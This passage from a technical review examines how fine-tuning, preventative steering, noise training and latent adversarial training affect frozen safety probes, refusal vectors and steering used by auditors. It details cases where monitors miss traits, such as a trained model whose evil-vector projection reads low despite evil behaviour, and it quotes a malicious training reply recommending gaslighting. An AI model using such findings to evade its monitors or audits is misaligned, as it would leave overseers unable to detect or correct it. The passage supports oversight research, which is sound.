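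The safety direction, a difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts, still turned by 30 to 35 degrees under distillation and 17 to 34 degrees under instruction tuning. In the toy model, a rotation of 31 degrees leaves a frozen probe with 86% of the signal, which would lower an AUC of 0.923 by only about 0.03. The probes on the distilled models kept slightly more, 88 to 98% of the separation between the classes, perhaps because some of the rotation was into directions that don't affect the probe's output. Tsatsos also measured 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as one for prompt length, and they turned by similar amounts. A rotated direction is therefore poor evidence that training has targeted a property, and the angle doesn't reliably show whether the probe still works.

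Why these probes held up so much better than Duan's is unclear. Tsatsos averaged hidden states over the last eight tokens of plain text, whereas Duan read a single token at the end of a chat-formatted prompt, which may be easier to disturb. But Duan's probes on the model's responses decayed more than those on its prompts (0.082 against 0.030 over 12 cells), which counts against the single-token explanation. Tsatsos also picked a good layer for each probe, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, since a simpler probe lost at most 0.030 at any layer. Neither study varied these choices one at a time.

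### Rankings that hold while alarms fail

A probe that keeps its AUC may still need a new alarm threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and kept it fixed across 16 public model updates. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, for a total of 18 probes. No probe's AUC changed by more than 0.0058, and none failed Duan's criteria, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten cases. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when Mistral-7B was updated to a chat model.

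The probe can also start to miss more harmful prompts. Between two versions of Mistral's chat model, the share it caught fell from 74% to 37%, although its AUC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973. Shire and Kim could explain most of the changes in false alarms using only the mean and spread of the scores on harmless prompts. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to 1%, and refit probes separated the two classes as well as before. A monitor that raises far too many alarms, or stops raising them, may therefore have lost none of its ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

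### Describing a state by its distances to examples

If fine-tuning moves hidden states around, one remedy is to describe each state by its position relative to other states. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose a fixed set of reference examples a₁ to aₖ, called anchors, and replace the hidden state h(x) with its angles to theirs:

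r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ))]

where angle(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)). In two dimensions, with anchors at 0 and 90 degrees, a state at 30 degrees becomes (30, 60). If the whole space turns by 40 degrees, anchors included, the description is still (30, 60). It also has one number per anchor, however wide the model is, so a probe trained on one model can run on another. Bakker and Louizos prefer a "global" version, which joins the hidden states from all layers into one long vector before measuring the angles.

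Probes transferred between unrelated models kept, on average, between 85% and 99% of their AUC above chance, depending on the task. Some failed completely. A transferred probe for whether a mathematical solution would turn out correct scored 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on that model reached 0.787, so the information was present but the transferred probe did not detect it.

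Bakker and Louizos also repeated part of Duan's test, using XSTest prompts and two Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on 256 or 512 refusal examples. Ordinary probes lost 0.080 to 0.098 of AUC on the 3B model and 0.048 to 0.081 on the 7B model. Global anchored probes lost 0.033 to 0.042 on the 3B model and 0.001 to 0.012 on the 7B model. Single-layer anchored probes did better than ordinary ones on the 3B model but usually worse on the 7B model, where they lost up to 0.130. The anchors alone therefore don't explain the stability, and much of it may come from pooling several layers.

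Those results used the anchors' hidden states from the original model. If fine-tuning had only rotated the space, recomputing the anchors in the updated model would have cancelled the change exactly. Recomputing them roughly halved the losses of single-layer probes on the larger model, but it did not reliably help the global probes and sometimes made them worse. Fine-tuning must therefore have changed the angles between examples as well.

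These figures also don't fit well with Duan's. Duan found that probes on the same XSTest prompts were the most stable of the four, with a median loss of 0.005, and the two studies share one model. Duan reports medians over all updates, while Bakker and Louizos report means after refusal training, so a few bad layers could account for some of the difference. Even so, an auditor can't rely on a published ranking of the monitors from fragile to stable.

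### What a matched control must share

When a frozen probe fails after invariance training, the disturbance may not be the cause, since 43 to 54% of Duan's cells showed a big drop after fine-tuning without one. The experiment needs a control model with the same starting weights, data, adapter size and number of training steps, but no disturbance. If a probe falls from 0.95 to 0.84 after training with noise and to 0.86 in the control, the noise accounts for at most 0.02 of the drop, and even that could be chance. Duan's safety adapters that differed only in their random seed had median drops up to 0.024 apart, so a convincing comparison needs several runs of each kind.

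Noise training and its control must use the same data. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on either general instructions or safety data, with the same number of examples and training steps. After 100 steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.4 times its target with the general data and 10.5 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. A researcher who compared noise training on safety data with a control trained on general instructions could easily attribute the effect of the data to the noise.

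Refit probes need the control as well. If supervised fine-tuning would have raised a probe's accuracy from 0.79 to 0.95, as it did for OLMo, a disturbed model whose refit probe stays at 0.79 has missed that gain, but a comparison with the base model would show no loss. The refit probes must also use equal numbers of labels, because a probe trained on too few can miss information that is still present. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found that a probe for true statements needed about 8,200 labels to get halfway from guessing to its best performance on a model with half a billion parameters, but only 240 on one with 72 billion.

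The same caution applies to tools that intervene. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the truthfulness direction stayed similar after post-training, and that a vector from the base model still steered the post-trained one. The refusal direction changed, and the base model's version worked poorly afterwards. An old refusal vector that has stopped working is therefore evidence of absorption only if it still works in the control. Causal traces, which Du and colleagues made by swapping hidden states between true and false statements, were more stable. For Llama-3.1-8B, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 to nearly 1. But they rescaled each map to its own range before comparing them, which would hide a uniform weakening of the effects, so a control for absorption has to compare the raw effects.

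### Larger models and other monitors

Most of this evidence comes from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest model Tsatsos tested had 32 billion. Wu and Wei give some reason to expect probes to work better on larger models. As Qwen2.5 grew from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the AUC of probes that distinguish true from false statements rose from 0.82 to 0.944. However, they trained new probes for each model, so their result doesn't show how long a frozen probe keeps working as a model is fine-tuned.

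The studies cover an even narrower range of monitors. Most of the probes they tracked detect a property of the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful, which can be partly inferred from the text alone. On Tsatsos's second set of prompts, a classifier that saw only the text reached an AUC of 0.640, against 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes. An auditor worried about deception or hidden goals needs a probe that detects something about the model that the prompt does not reveal. None of these studies tracked a frozen deception probe through updates, so for deception probes the control would have to provide the baseline as well as the comparison.

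## What happens to steering after training with a steering vector switched on?

Two studies examined models trained with a steering vector active. Grant and colleagues measured where the hidden states ended up. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) steered the finished models and recorded how they responded. This is the most direct evidence on the question, because in both studies training worked against the same tool an auditor would later use.

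### Training with the vector on

In preventative steering, the developer adds a trait's own vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Grant and colleagues write the change at one layer as

h̃ = h + εv

where h is the layer's normal output, v is the trait vector and ε is the strength. The vector stays fixed, and training changes only the weights.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the trait "evil". Grant and colleagues computed v as the average hidden state over the model's answers under an evil system prompt, minus the average under a neutral one. They added v after layer 20 of 28, at every token position, with ε = 2. They trained the model on 4,681 conversations with malicious replies. In one, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the assistant recommends gaslighting that person.

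After training, with the vector off, the model answered 20 questions ten times each, and another language model scored each answer for evil from 0 to 100. The original model scored 0.0. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score to 91.7, while fine-tuning with the vector on raised it to 33.3. Training with stronger vectors led to lower scores, from 63.3 at ε = 1 to 2.8 at ε = 9.

A random vector of the same length barely helped, leaving 98% of the undefended score, and a sycophancy vector of that length left 95%. This rules out the simple explanation that the model learns to be evil only when something unusual is present in its hidden states, because then any vector would have worked.

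The protection also blocked harmless learning. Grant and colleagues rewrote the malicious replies in capital letters, a style that a selective defence should allow the model to learn. After training on these replies, the undefended model wrote 99% of its letters as capitals. With the vector on, this fell to 51% at ε = 2 and 12% at ε = 3.

### Which way training pushes

To find out how the vector protects the model, Grant and colleagues measured the direction in which training tries to move the hidden state. If L is the training loss, gradient descent pushes h along −∂L/∂h. They computed

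C = cos(−∂L/∂h, v)

which is positive when training pushes towards the trait and negative when it pushes away. On the evil data, before any fine-tuning, C averaged +0.0122 without the vector and −0.0214 with it. Both numbers are small because the hidden state has thousands of dimensions and the data teach many other things. A random vector also creates pressure against itself, but it doesn't reverse the push towards evil.

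The reversal follows from the chain rule. Since the developer adds εv at every token position t,

dL/dε = Σₜ (∂L/∂hₜ)·v

The total push along v therefore changes sign at the strength where the loss stops falling and starts to rise, which was about ε = 0.75 on the evil data. Below this point, the vector supplies part of the shift along v that fits the data, so the weights have less to learn. Anthropic gave this explanation for preventative steering. Above this point, the vector supplies too much, and the weights learn to subtract the excess. The main experiment used ε = 2, well above this point.

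Grant and colleagues then trained without steering for one pass through the data and altered the gradient directly. Forcing its component along v to point away from the trait cut the evil score from 90.0 to 0.5. Forcing it towards the trait produced a score of 97.7 even on harmless data, though the answers became much less coherent. The direction of this component therefore affects what the model learns. It does not explain all of the protection from preventative steering, because deleting the component during steering raised the score only from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below the 90.0 reached with no defence.

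The reversal also appeared for other traits and models, but a stronger reversal did not reliably mean that the defence worked better. On the same Qwen model, hallucination fell only from 99.3 to 86.0 despite a strong reversal.

### Does this fit compensation?

The weights compensate for the vector by learning an opposite shift, which remains when the vector is removed. The hidden states showed this shift. With the vector off, their average projection on the evil vector fell from −22.8 to −30.2 during training, varying by only 0.6 over the second half. Undefended training raised it to −16.8.

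The gradient measurements support this. During training, C with the vector on shrank in magnitude from −0.0226 to −0.0040, so the weights and the vector had nearly reached a balance. With the vector off, C grew from 0.0122 to 0.0308, so removing the vector left the model further from what would fit the data than it had been at the start.

Compensation also explains why preventative steering can remove a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues first trained a model to be evil (it scored 91.7 for the trait), then continued training on the same data with the vector on. At ε = 2, it ended 61.0 points below a model that continued without the vector. They also trained fresh models with the vector on, and at every strength tried in both settings, the two reductions differed by at most 2.8 points. The final score depended on the vector's strength and hardly at all on the starting point.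 The toy network behaves the same way, because its best bias is −ε whatever bias it starts with.

Since the shift is visible at the steered layer, the layers up to it must have learned at least part of it. Later layers may have changed too, for instance by responding less to the evil direction. Measuring this would require steering the finished model at several strengths, and Grant and colleagues report no such dose-response curve. If compensation is the only change, the curve should have kept its slope and shifted by about ε. In that case, an auditor could restore the conditions of training by adding 2v to the finished model, and the malicious answers should return.

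### What the trait vector reads afterwards

Overseers also use trait vectors to monitor models, taking a higher projection as a sign of more of the trait. The table shows Grant and colleagues' projections alongside the evil scores. It includes a model trained by inoculation prompting, in which the developer puts an instruction to be evil in the training prompts and later removes it. For the projections, all four models processed the same evil training texts, with no vector or added instruction. Only the differences between projections are meaningful.

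| Model | Projection on the evil vector | Evil score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −22.9 | 0.0 |
| Undefended fine-tuning | −17.2 | 91.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | −20.7 | 31.6 |
| Preventative steering | −29.9 | 33.3 |

The model trained with preventative steering has a lower projection onto the evil vector than the original model, although its answers are clearly more evil. Its projection is also 9.2 units below that of the inoculated model, which behaves about as badly. An auditor who flagged every model with a higher projection than the original would catch the inoculated model but miss the one trained with preventative steering.

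This is indirect evidence about monitoring, because the models were reading fixed texts rather than writing their own answers. An equal shift of every hidden state would leave the AUC unchanged, but it would make an alarm threshold taken from the original model too high. Neither Grant and colleagues nor Bhalla and colleagues tested the vector as a monitor after training. The test would take little work, since the 200 scored answers already exist and would only need readings from the frozen vector.

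Behavioural tests can also miss the remaining trait. Grant and colleagues used the same short system prompt in training and testing. When they switched to Qwen's default system prompt, the score after preventative steering fell from 33.3 to 4.8, while the undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points. An auditor who used the default prompt would see a model that looks nearly harmless, and a frozen monitor could easily give the same result.

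Re-estimating the vector can fail because the usual method needs answers that display the trait, and a well-defended model may refuse to write them. Grant and colleagues had this problem with an ordinary chat model, Qwen3-4B. None of its 1,000 answers under the evil prompts counted as evil, and the resulting vector separated refusals from normal answers instead. They then had Qwen3-4B read evil answers written by a larger model and computed the vector from Qwen3-4B's hidden states. Adding this vector made Qwen3-4B produce evil text, so an auditor could use the same workaround on a model that no longer displays the trait.

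### Side effects on refusal

Chen and Arditi, who co-wrote *Persona vectors*, recommended preventative steering in follow-up experiments in 2025 because it preserved accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. They did not check whether it affected refusal. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested this effect in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three chat models on data that teach hallucination or sycophancy while adding the matching vector at strengths from 0 to 3, then measured how often harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark succeeded.

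The hallucination vector had a much larger effect on harmful requests than on hallucination:

| Model | Attack success at strength 0 | Attack success at strength 3 | Hallucination score at strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Most of the drop in attack success had occurred by strength 1.25, where the hallucination score was still above 96% on every model. Tang and colleagues suggest that the vector was largely undoing damage caused by the data. Attack success on Llama was 61% after fine-tuning on the hallucination data alone, compared with 8% after fine-tuning on the sycophancy data.

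The improvement was incomplete, as Qwen2.5-7B still complied with roughly 25 to 30% of XSTest's unsafe prompts at high strengths. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama, it raised attack success on HarmBench from 8.2% to 11.9%. On Qwen2.5-14B, attack success began and ended at 48%, while compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59%. Every figure comes from a single run, so the small shifts could be chance, but falls of 39 to 85 points on all three models are hard to dismiss. MMLU accuracy did not reveal these falls, varying by at most 2.1 points within any series of strengths.

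The shift a model learns in order to counteract one trait vector during training can therefore change behaviour that seems unrelated to that trait. Grant and colleagues found a similar but uneven overlap. At strength 5, the evil vector reduced learned sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, while the sycophancy vector reduced learned evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. An auditor who recalibrates only the monitor for the targeted trait may miss changes in other traits. Tang and colleagues measured behaviour but did not try to monitor or steer their trained models.

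### Steering the finished models

Bhalla and colleagues did steer their models after training, though along a refusal vector instead of a trait vector. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In the open dataset Dolci, some chosen answers comply with harmful requests while the rejected answers refuse, so training on it makes models less safe. They tried several ways to prevent this, two of which involved steering.

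The refusal vector v, computed before DPO, is the average hidden state on harmful prompts minus the average on harmless ones. Adding αv with a positive α pushes the model towards refusal, and a negative α pushes it towards compliance. *Amplification steering* applies a negative α while the model processes the chosen answers in a small share of the preference pairs, selected by how strongly refusal shows up in the chosen answer compared with the rejected one. Training then has to change the weights to favour refusal more strongly, so that a chosen refusal is likely despite this push.

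*Explain-away steering* applies the vector on the rejected answers instead. This is meant to make the rejected refusals likely, so that training removes less refusal from the weights. The paper's main text describes steering towards refusal, but its results table lists α = −10, which would push towards compliance under the paper's formula.

After training, Bhalla and colleagues tested whether the refusal vector still worked. They used 800 of 1,000 harmful and harmless prompts to estimate a new refusal vector for each trained model. On the other 200, they steered each model at a range of strengths, once with the original vector and once with the model's new one. A separate classifier marked which answers were refusals and which were harmful.

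A flat dose-response curve after training could mean that the refusal direction has rotated or that the model has become less steerable. Testing both vectors distinguishes these causes, because rotation would weaken only the original vector, while a loss of steerability would weaken both.

For most training methods, both the original vector and the new one worked about as well as before. These methods were plain DPO, removing the harmful pairs, explain-away steering and reward shaping, which changes the loss function. Amplification steering was the only exception. It weakened the original vector and, to a lesser extent, the new one, which suggests both some rotation and a drop in steerability. The drop appeared only when steering towards compliance, the direction in which the vector had pushed during training. Bhalla and colleagues plot the curves but don't quantify the drop.

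### What kind of loss is it?

In the toy model, a new vector that works as poorly as the old one suggests a lower output weight. In this experiment, rescaling could also be the cause, because Bhalla and colleagues scaled every vector to length one before steering. If training had doubled the refusal signal, a new difference of means would be twice as long, and the extra length would restore its effect. Scaling it to length one removes that extra length, so both vectors would look weak.

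Rescaling is plausible here because a stronger refusal signal on harmful prompts would help a network withstand the push towards compliance. Bhalla and colleagues also computed the length of each difference before normalising it, which could reveal rescaling, but they don't use it to interpret the curves.

Compensation is another candidate, and refusal rates can hide it. Suppose a model refuses harmful prompts at a rate of σ(4 + α), where σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. It refuses 98% of them without steering and 12% at α = −6. Now compare two trained versions:

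| Model | No steering | α = −6 | Strength for 50% refusal | Strength for 12% refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, σ(4 + α) | 98% | 12% | −4 | −6 |
| Compensation, σ(9 + α) | Over 99.9% | 95% | −9 | −11 |
| Half the slope, σ(4 + α/2) | 98% | 73% | −8 | −12 |

In the straight-line toy model, compensation is visible as soon as the vector is switched off, because the starting point has moved. Here the refusal rate without steering was already close to 100%, so the move barely shows, and both trained versions look harder to steer. They differ in the steep part of the curve, where going from 50% to 12% refusal takes two units of steering under compensation and four under the lower slope.

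Reward shaping provides a useful comparison, because it strengthens refusal without touching the hidden states. Bhalla and colleagues scored every answer for refusal with the original model, standardised the scores, and added them to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(βΔ + λ(s⁺ − s⁻))

A pair's influence on training is proportional to σ(−βΔ − λ(s⁺ − s⁻)), where Δ measures how far training has already favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one, β is a constant, s⁺ and s⁻ are the refusal scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and λ is a negative weight. Without shaping, this value is 0.5 at the start, when Δ is zero. With λ = −2, it starts at 0.12 for a pair whose chosen answer scores one unit lower on refusal than the rejected one, and at 0.88 if the chosen answer scores one unit higher. The model therefore learns less from the pairs that teach compliance and more from those that teach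 refusal.

The next table gives the average share of harmful responses on several safety benchmarks, using the best setting of each method:

| Model | Plain DPO | Amplification steering | Reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7% | 5.9% | 4.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 13.2% | 9.4% | 1.4% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 14.3% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 19.7% | 17.9% | 0.3% |

Amplification steering and reward shaping made Llama similarly safe, but only amplification steering made it harder to steer. A stronger tendency to refuse is therefore probably not enough to make the model harder to steer, and the steering during training is the likelier cause. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since the two methods act on different pairs and with different strengths. Both also made the model answer fewer harmless requests, 82.0% after amplification steering and 84.4% after reward shaping, compared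 with 98.8% after plain DPO.

Training with a vector on did not always reduce steerability either. Explain-away steering left the refusal vector working and cut harmful responses on the 70B model to 8.8%, about half the rate after amplification steering. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that steering at a fixed layer pushes training to counteract the intervention, while reward shaping does not constrain how training lowers the loss.

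### One lever for attackers and auditors

The harmful-response rates above come from dangerous requests and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. The dose-response curves instead show how the model holds up when someone changes its hidden states. An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights can steer it towards compliance. The flatter curve after amplification steering means that steering of a given strength has less effect, which gives developers who release weights protection against such attacks.

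An auditor may also want to steer the model away from refusing, because the auditor learns little about what a model could have answered when it refuses a dangerous question. If the attacker and the auditor use the same vector at the same layer and strength, they get the same result. The same measurement might then count as robustness for a developer and as a loss of steerability for an auditor.

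How much an attacker or an auditor loses depends on the mechanism. If training rescaled the refusal signal or learned an opposite shift, a stronger push brings the old behaviour back. This also works if training lowered the output weight, until the push is so strong that it damages the text. In these cases, an attacker or auditor who tries several strengths would get through. Rerouting would stop both until one of them found the new site. A flatter curve at familiar strengths therefore doesn't prove that the model will keep out a determined attacker or that the refusal vector no longer matters.

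An auditor inside the company may know which layer and vector the developer used, and may have the model from before training for comparison. An outside auditor who receives only the finished weights has no more to work with than the attacker.

They also don't always need the same direction. An auditor who wants to know how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test would suppress its representation of being tested, and a developer worried about misuse has little reason to train against that vector. In principle, a developer could make refusal resistant to steering and leave everything else steerable. But Bhalla and colleagues tested only the refusal vector, so it is unclear whether other vectors also lose their effect. This is worth checking because Grant and colleagues found an overlap between evil and sycophancy.

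The case for amplification steering is weakest when the developer keeps the weights private, because outsiders then cannot steer the model. In that case, resistance to steering protects only against someone who steals the weights, and it makes the vector less effective for the developer's own auditors. Reward shaping produced fewer harmful responses on all four models and left the vector working.

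## Does training under noise or latent attack blur internal signals?

In preventative steering, the developer adds the same vector throughout training, so the weights can learn one opposite shift. Training under noise or latent attack changes the disturbance with each example, either by drawing it at random or by finding the most damaging one. No single shift can cancel these disturbances. The toy network predicts that the model will instead become invariant to them or make its internal signal larger, and neither should make probes less accurate.

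### How large is the noise?

Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added noise to the token vectors before the first layer while fine-tuning language models on instructions. They drew each number in the noise uniformly between −1 and 1, then multiplied it by

α/√(Ld)

where L is the number of tokens, d is the width of the vectors and α sets the strength. Their aim was better answers, not robustness. After training on the Alpaca instruction dataset, GPT-4 preferred Llama 2 7B's answers to those of an older OpenAI model 29.8% of the time without the noise and 64.7% with it. An auditor may therefore meet a noise-trained model whose developer never thought about interpretability.

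For a sequence of 512 tokens, a width of 4,096 and α = 5, the square root of length times width is about 1,448, so the scale is 0.0035. A uniform number between −1 and 1 has a standard deviation of 1/√3, so the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of about 0.002.

Causal tracing adds noise in the same place as NEFTune, but usually much more of it. For GPT-J, which has the same width, Meng and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.025, about 12 times NEFTune's. If 0.025 is three times the ordinary spread of GPT-J's token vectors, as in their main experiment, NEFTune's noise would be a quarter of that spread. The gap is smaller for short texts because NEFTune's formula divides by √L. A 64-token example at α = 15, the strongest setting that Jain and colleagues used for training, would get noise of 0.017 per entry, two thirds of what Meng and colleagues used.

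Jain and colleagues checked 5,200 training examples and found that every noised token vector stayed closest to its original token at noise strengths up to 15. This test is easy to pass, because random noise in thousands of dimensions rarely points from one token towards another. They also found that noise training hardly changed the similarities between token vectors, but this doesn't show whether it blurred signals in the layers above.

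One of their experiments does bear on whether the signal grew. A network could make this noise relatively smaller by enlarging its token vectors, but enlarging anything later would enlarge the noise too. When they froze the token vectors, the model won 61.1% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT, against 62.6% with the vectors free to change and 48.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on larger token vectors.

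### Training against the worst disturbance

Latent adversarial training replaces random noise with a disturbance computed to do harm. Write f for the layers up to the disturbed one and g for the rest. For prompts xᵢ with desired answers yᵢ, training looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of loss(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

The inner maximization finds the disturbance δᵢ, no longer than ε, that makes the desired answer least likely. The outer minimization changes the weights to make that answer likely anyway. In practice, the developer alternates between taking a few gradient steps on δᵢ with the weights fixed and updating the weights with δᵢ fixed.

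When ε is small, the worst disturbance points along the gradient of the loss, and the inner maximum is approximately

loss + ε‖∂loss/∂h‖

Like training with random noise, adversarial training penalises sensitivity, but it concentrates on the most sensitive direction. A random vector in 4,096 dimensions typically has only 1/64 of its length along any given direction, whereas the adversarial vector lies entirely along the most sensitive one. If either kind of training makes a model harder to steer, adversarial training is more likely to do so.

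Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used a targeted version, in which δ makes a specific harmful answer likely instead of making the desired answer unlikely. They disturbed four layers at once, each with its own limit, and combined this with adversarial training on the token vectors. On Llama 3 8B, the combined method cut the success rate of attacks that supply the opening words of the model's reply from 48.8% to 6.8%, while refusal training alone cut it to 13.5%. The combined method also lowered the MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%. These results cover only behaviour, so they don't show what happened to the hidden states.

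### The refusal direction in Llama 2

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined those states directly in three versions of Llama 2 7B: the standard chat model, one with further adversarial training on its token vectors, and one with latent adversarial training at layer 4. They expected latent adversarial training to spread refusal over more directions.

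For each version, they took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the hidden state at the last token, and subtracted one state from the other in each pair. Singular value decomposition then finds a set of directions at right angles to each other, ordered by how much of the variation in these differences each accounts for. They also computed each model's refusal direction at layer 14 of 32 as a difference of means, ablated it, and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests. In some of the tests in the table, they ablated a direction taken from another model.

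| Model | First component | Second component | Refusal, own direction ablated | Refusal, standard model's direction ablated | Refusal, latent model's direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
| Token-vector training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Latent training | 54% | 20% | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The first two components explain about 74% of the variation after latent adversarial training, compared with 54% in the standard model, so the signal became more concentrated. Most of the increase is in the second component, which rose from 5% to 20%, so the change is better described as a clearer plane than as a sharper single direction.

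Abbas and colleagues conclude that latent training made the model more vulnerable to ablation of its own direction, but their results don't establish this. The gap between the latent and standard models is 3.5 points, which could easily be chance. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 13.7% to 20.1% for the latent model and 16.9% to 23.9% for the standard model.

The result is the opposite when the direction is held fixed. Ablating the latent model's direction left a refusal rate of 16.9% in the latent model but only 10.8% in the standard one, and here the intervals do not overlap. The latent model also refused more often when the standard model's direction was ablated. So latent training seems to have made the model somewhat more resistant to the ablation of any given direction, while also yielding a direction whose ablation reduces refusals more in every model.

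The 38.1% for token-vector training needs the same care, because it falls to 13.7% when the latent model's direction is ablated instead. The higher figure came from a poor estimate of the model's own refusal direction, not from a refusal mechanism that survives ablation. An auditor who only computes a vector from the model under test could conclude that the model is robust when the vector is just a poor estimate.

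The evidence is also limited because each version is a single training run of a single model, and no version received the same extra fine-tuning without the disturbance. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that interventions along geometrically distinct refusal directions have nearly identical effects on behaviour, so a vector that suppresses refusal well is weak evidence about how the model represents refusal.

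### Did the signal grow?

In the toy network, a larger signal makes the two classes easier to tell apart, which could explain a clearer refusal direction. If everything outside the first two components stayed the same size, the shares in the table imply that the first component grew by a factor of about 1.4 and the second by about 2.7. But the shares would be the same if those two components stayed the same size and everything else shrank. We would need the raw lengths to distinguish these cases, and Abbas and colleagues report only percentages.

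A larger signal would not weaken ablation either, since ablation removes the whole component whatever its size. It could indirectly make ablation stronger, because a larger gap between harmful and harmless prompts allows a better estimate of the direction from 100 pairs. That would fit how well the latent model's direction works on the other two models. Steering at a fixed strength is a clearer test, because it should have less effect if the signal has grown.

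Abbas and colleagues' plots of layers 1, 2, 8 and 20 give some evidence that the signal did not grow. To drown out a disturbance at layer 4, the network would have to enlarge the signal at or before that layer, but harmful and harmless prompts looked less separable in these plots after latent training. However, the plots show only the two directions in which the hidden states vary most, which may not include the one that separates the classes. A probe refitted at each layer would have shown whether the early signal was weaker or just missing from the plots.

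Layer 14 remained the most effective place to ablate refusal in all three models, so refusal didn't move to a different depth. Ablating layers 2 to 4 of the latent model produced an unusual number of invalid responses, which Abbas and colleagues could only partly explain. An auditor might therefore be unable to use some early layers for interventions, even though the middle layers still respond.

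### More directions, same reading

In a later experiment, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (*Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, 2026) trained Llama 3.2 1B to refuse harmful requests while its current refusal directions were removed from the hidden states. They recomputed those directions as the model changed. They then counted how many directions they had to remove from the finished model before its refusal rate on harmful prompts was clearly below 30%.

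| Model | Directions removed | Refusal of harmless prompts before removal | Best linear probe for harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 7.8% | 99.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 5 | 6.2% | 99.1% |
| Trained without refusal directions, 1 epoch | 9 | 23.8% | 99.3% |
| Trained without refusal directions, 3 epochs | 12 | 21.2% | 99.2% |

The probes performed no worse, but the number of directions roughly doubled or tripled. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, which Abbas and colleagues lacked, makes it unlikely that extra training alone caused the increase. The result resembles the toy network with several copies of its signal, where an auditor has to change every copy.

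Part of the increase may come from the disturbed models' stronger initial tendency to refuse. They refused every harmful prompt and more than a fifth of harmless ones, so overcoming that tendency would take more removal even without extra copies. The number of directions that must be removed also depends on how the tester picks them. Merchan and colleagues tried another defence that raised the number from 4 to 11 under one selection rule, but under a different rule the defended model needed only 3 and the original had not reached the threshold after 20.

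The probe figures also have limits. Each is the accuracy at the model's best layer, so it would not show a loss at other layers. Harmfulness is also a property of the prompt that a model has to represent in order to refuse. A probe for something the training gives the model no reason to represent might do worse.

### Clearer features and missing ones

Older evidence suggests that training under disturbance makes networks easier to read. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found that people could directly visualise and manipulate the features of adversarially trained image models, and could approximately recover the original image from those features.

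Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*, trained networks to rebuild clean images from noisy ones. With more noise, fewer neurons responded to any one image, and many came to detect specific features such as edges. A rectifying neuron whose input is far below zero blocks the noise completely, so training keeps most neurons off and lets each switch on strongly for a few distinctive features. Larger weights would not make those features stand out from the noise, because they would also amplify the noise that entered with the image. Penalising sensitivity alone, as in Bishop's formula, did not produce this sparsity.

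Adversarial training may reduce superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This overlap is a nuisance for auditors because steering along one feature disturbs others. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), found that adversarial training reduced superposition in small artificial networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found that the reduction does not always occur and depends on how complex the task is relative to the network's capacity.

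*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network drops some features and so has fewer to store, which should worry an auditor. In the experiment, a network with 20 hidden dimensions had to reconstruct 100 features, 30 of them large (up to 6) and 70 small (up to 0.2). Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 small features at every setting tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two settings where features were rarest.

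The disturbance had a length of roughly 1, a tenth of the average input's length, so the network kept features larger than that and dropped smaller ones. In the single-value toy model, the best weight under latent attack has the same cut-off. Dropping a feature is erasure, but this network was built so that losing the small features barely affects performance.

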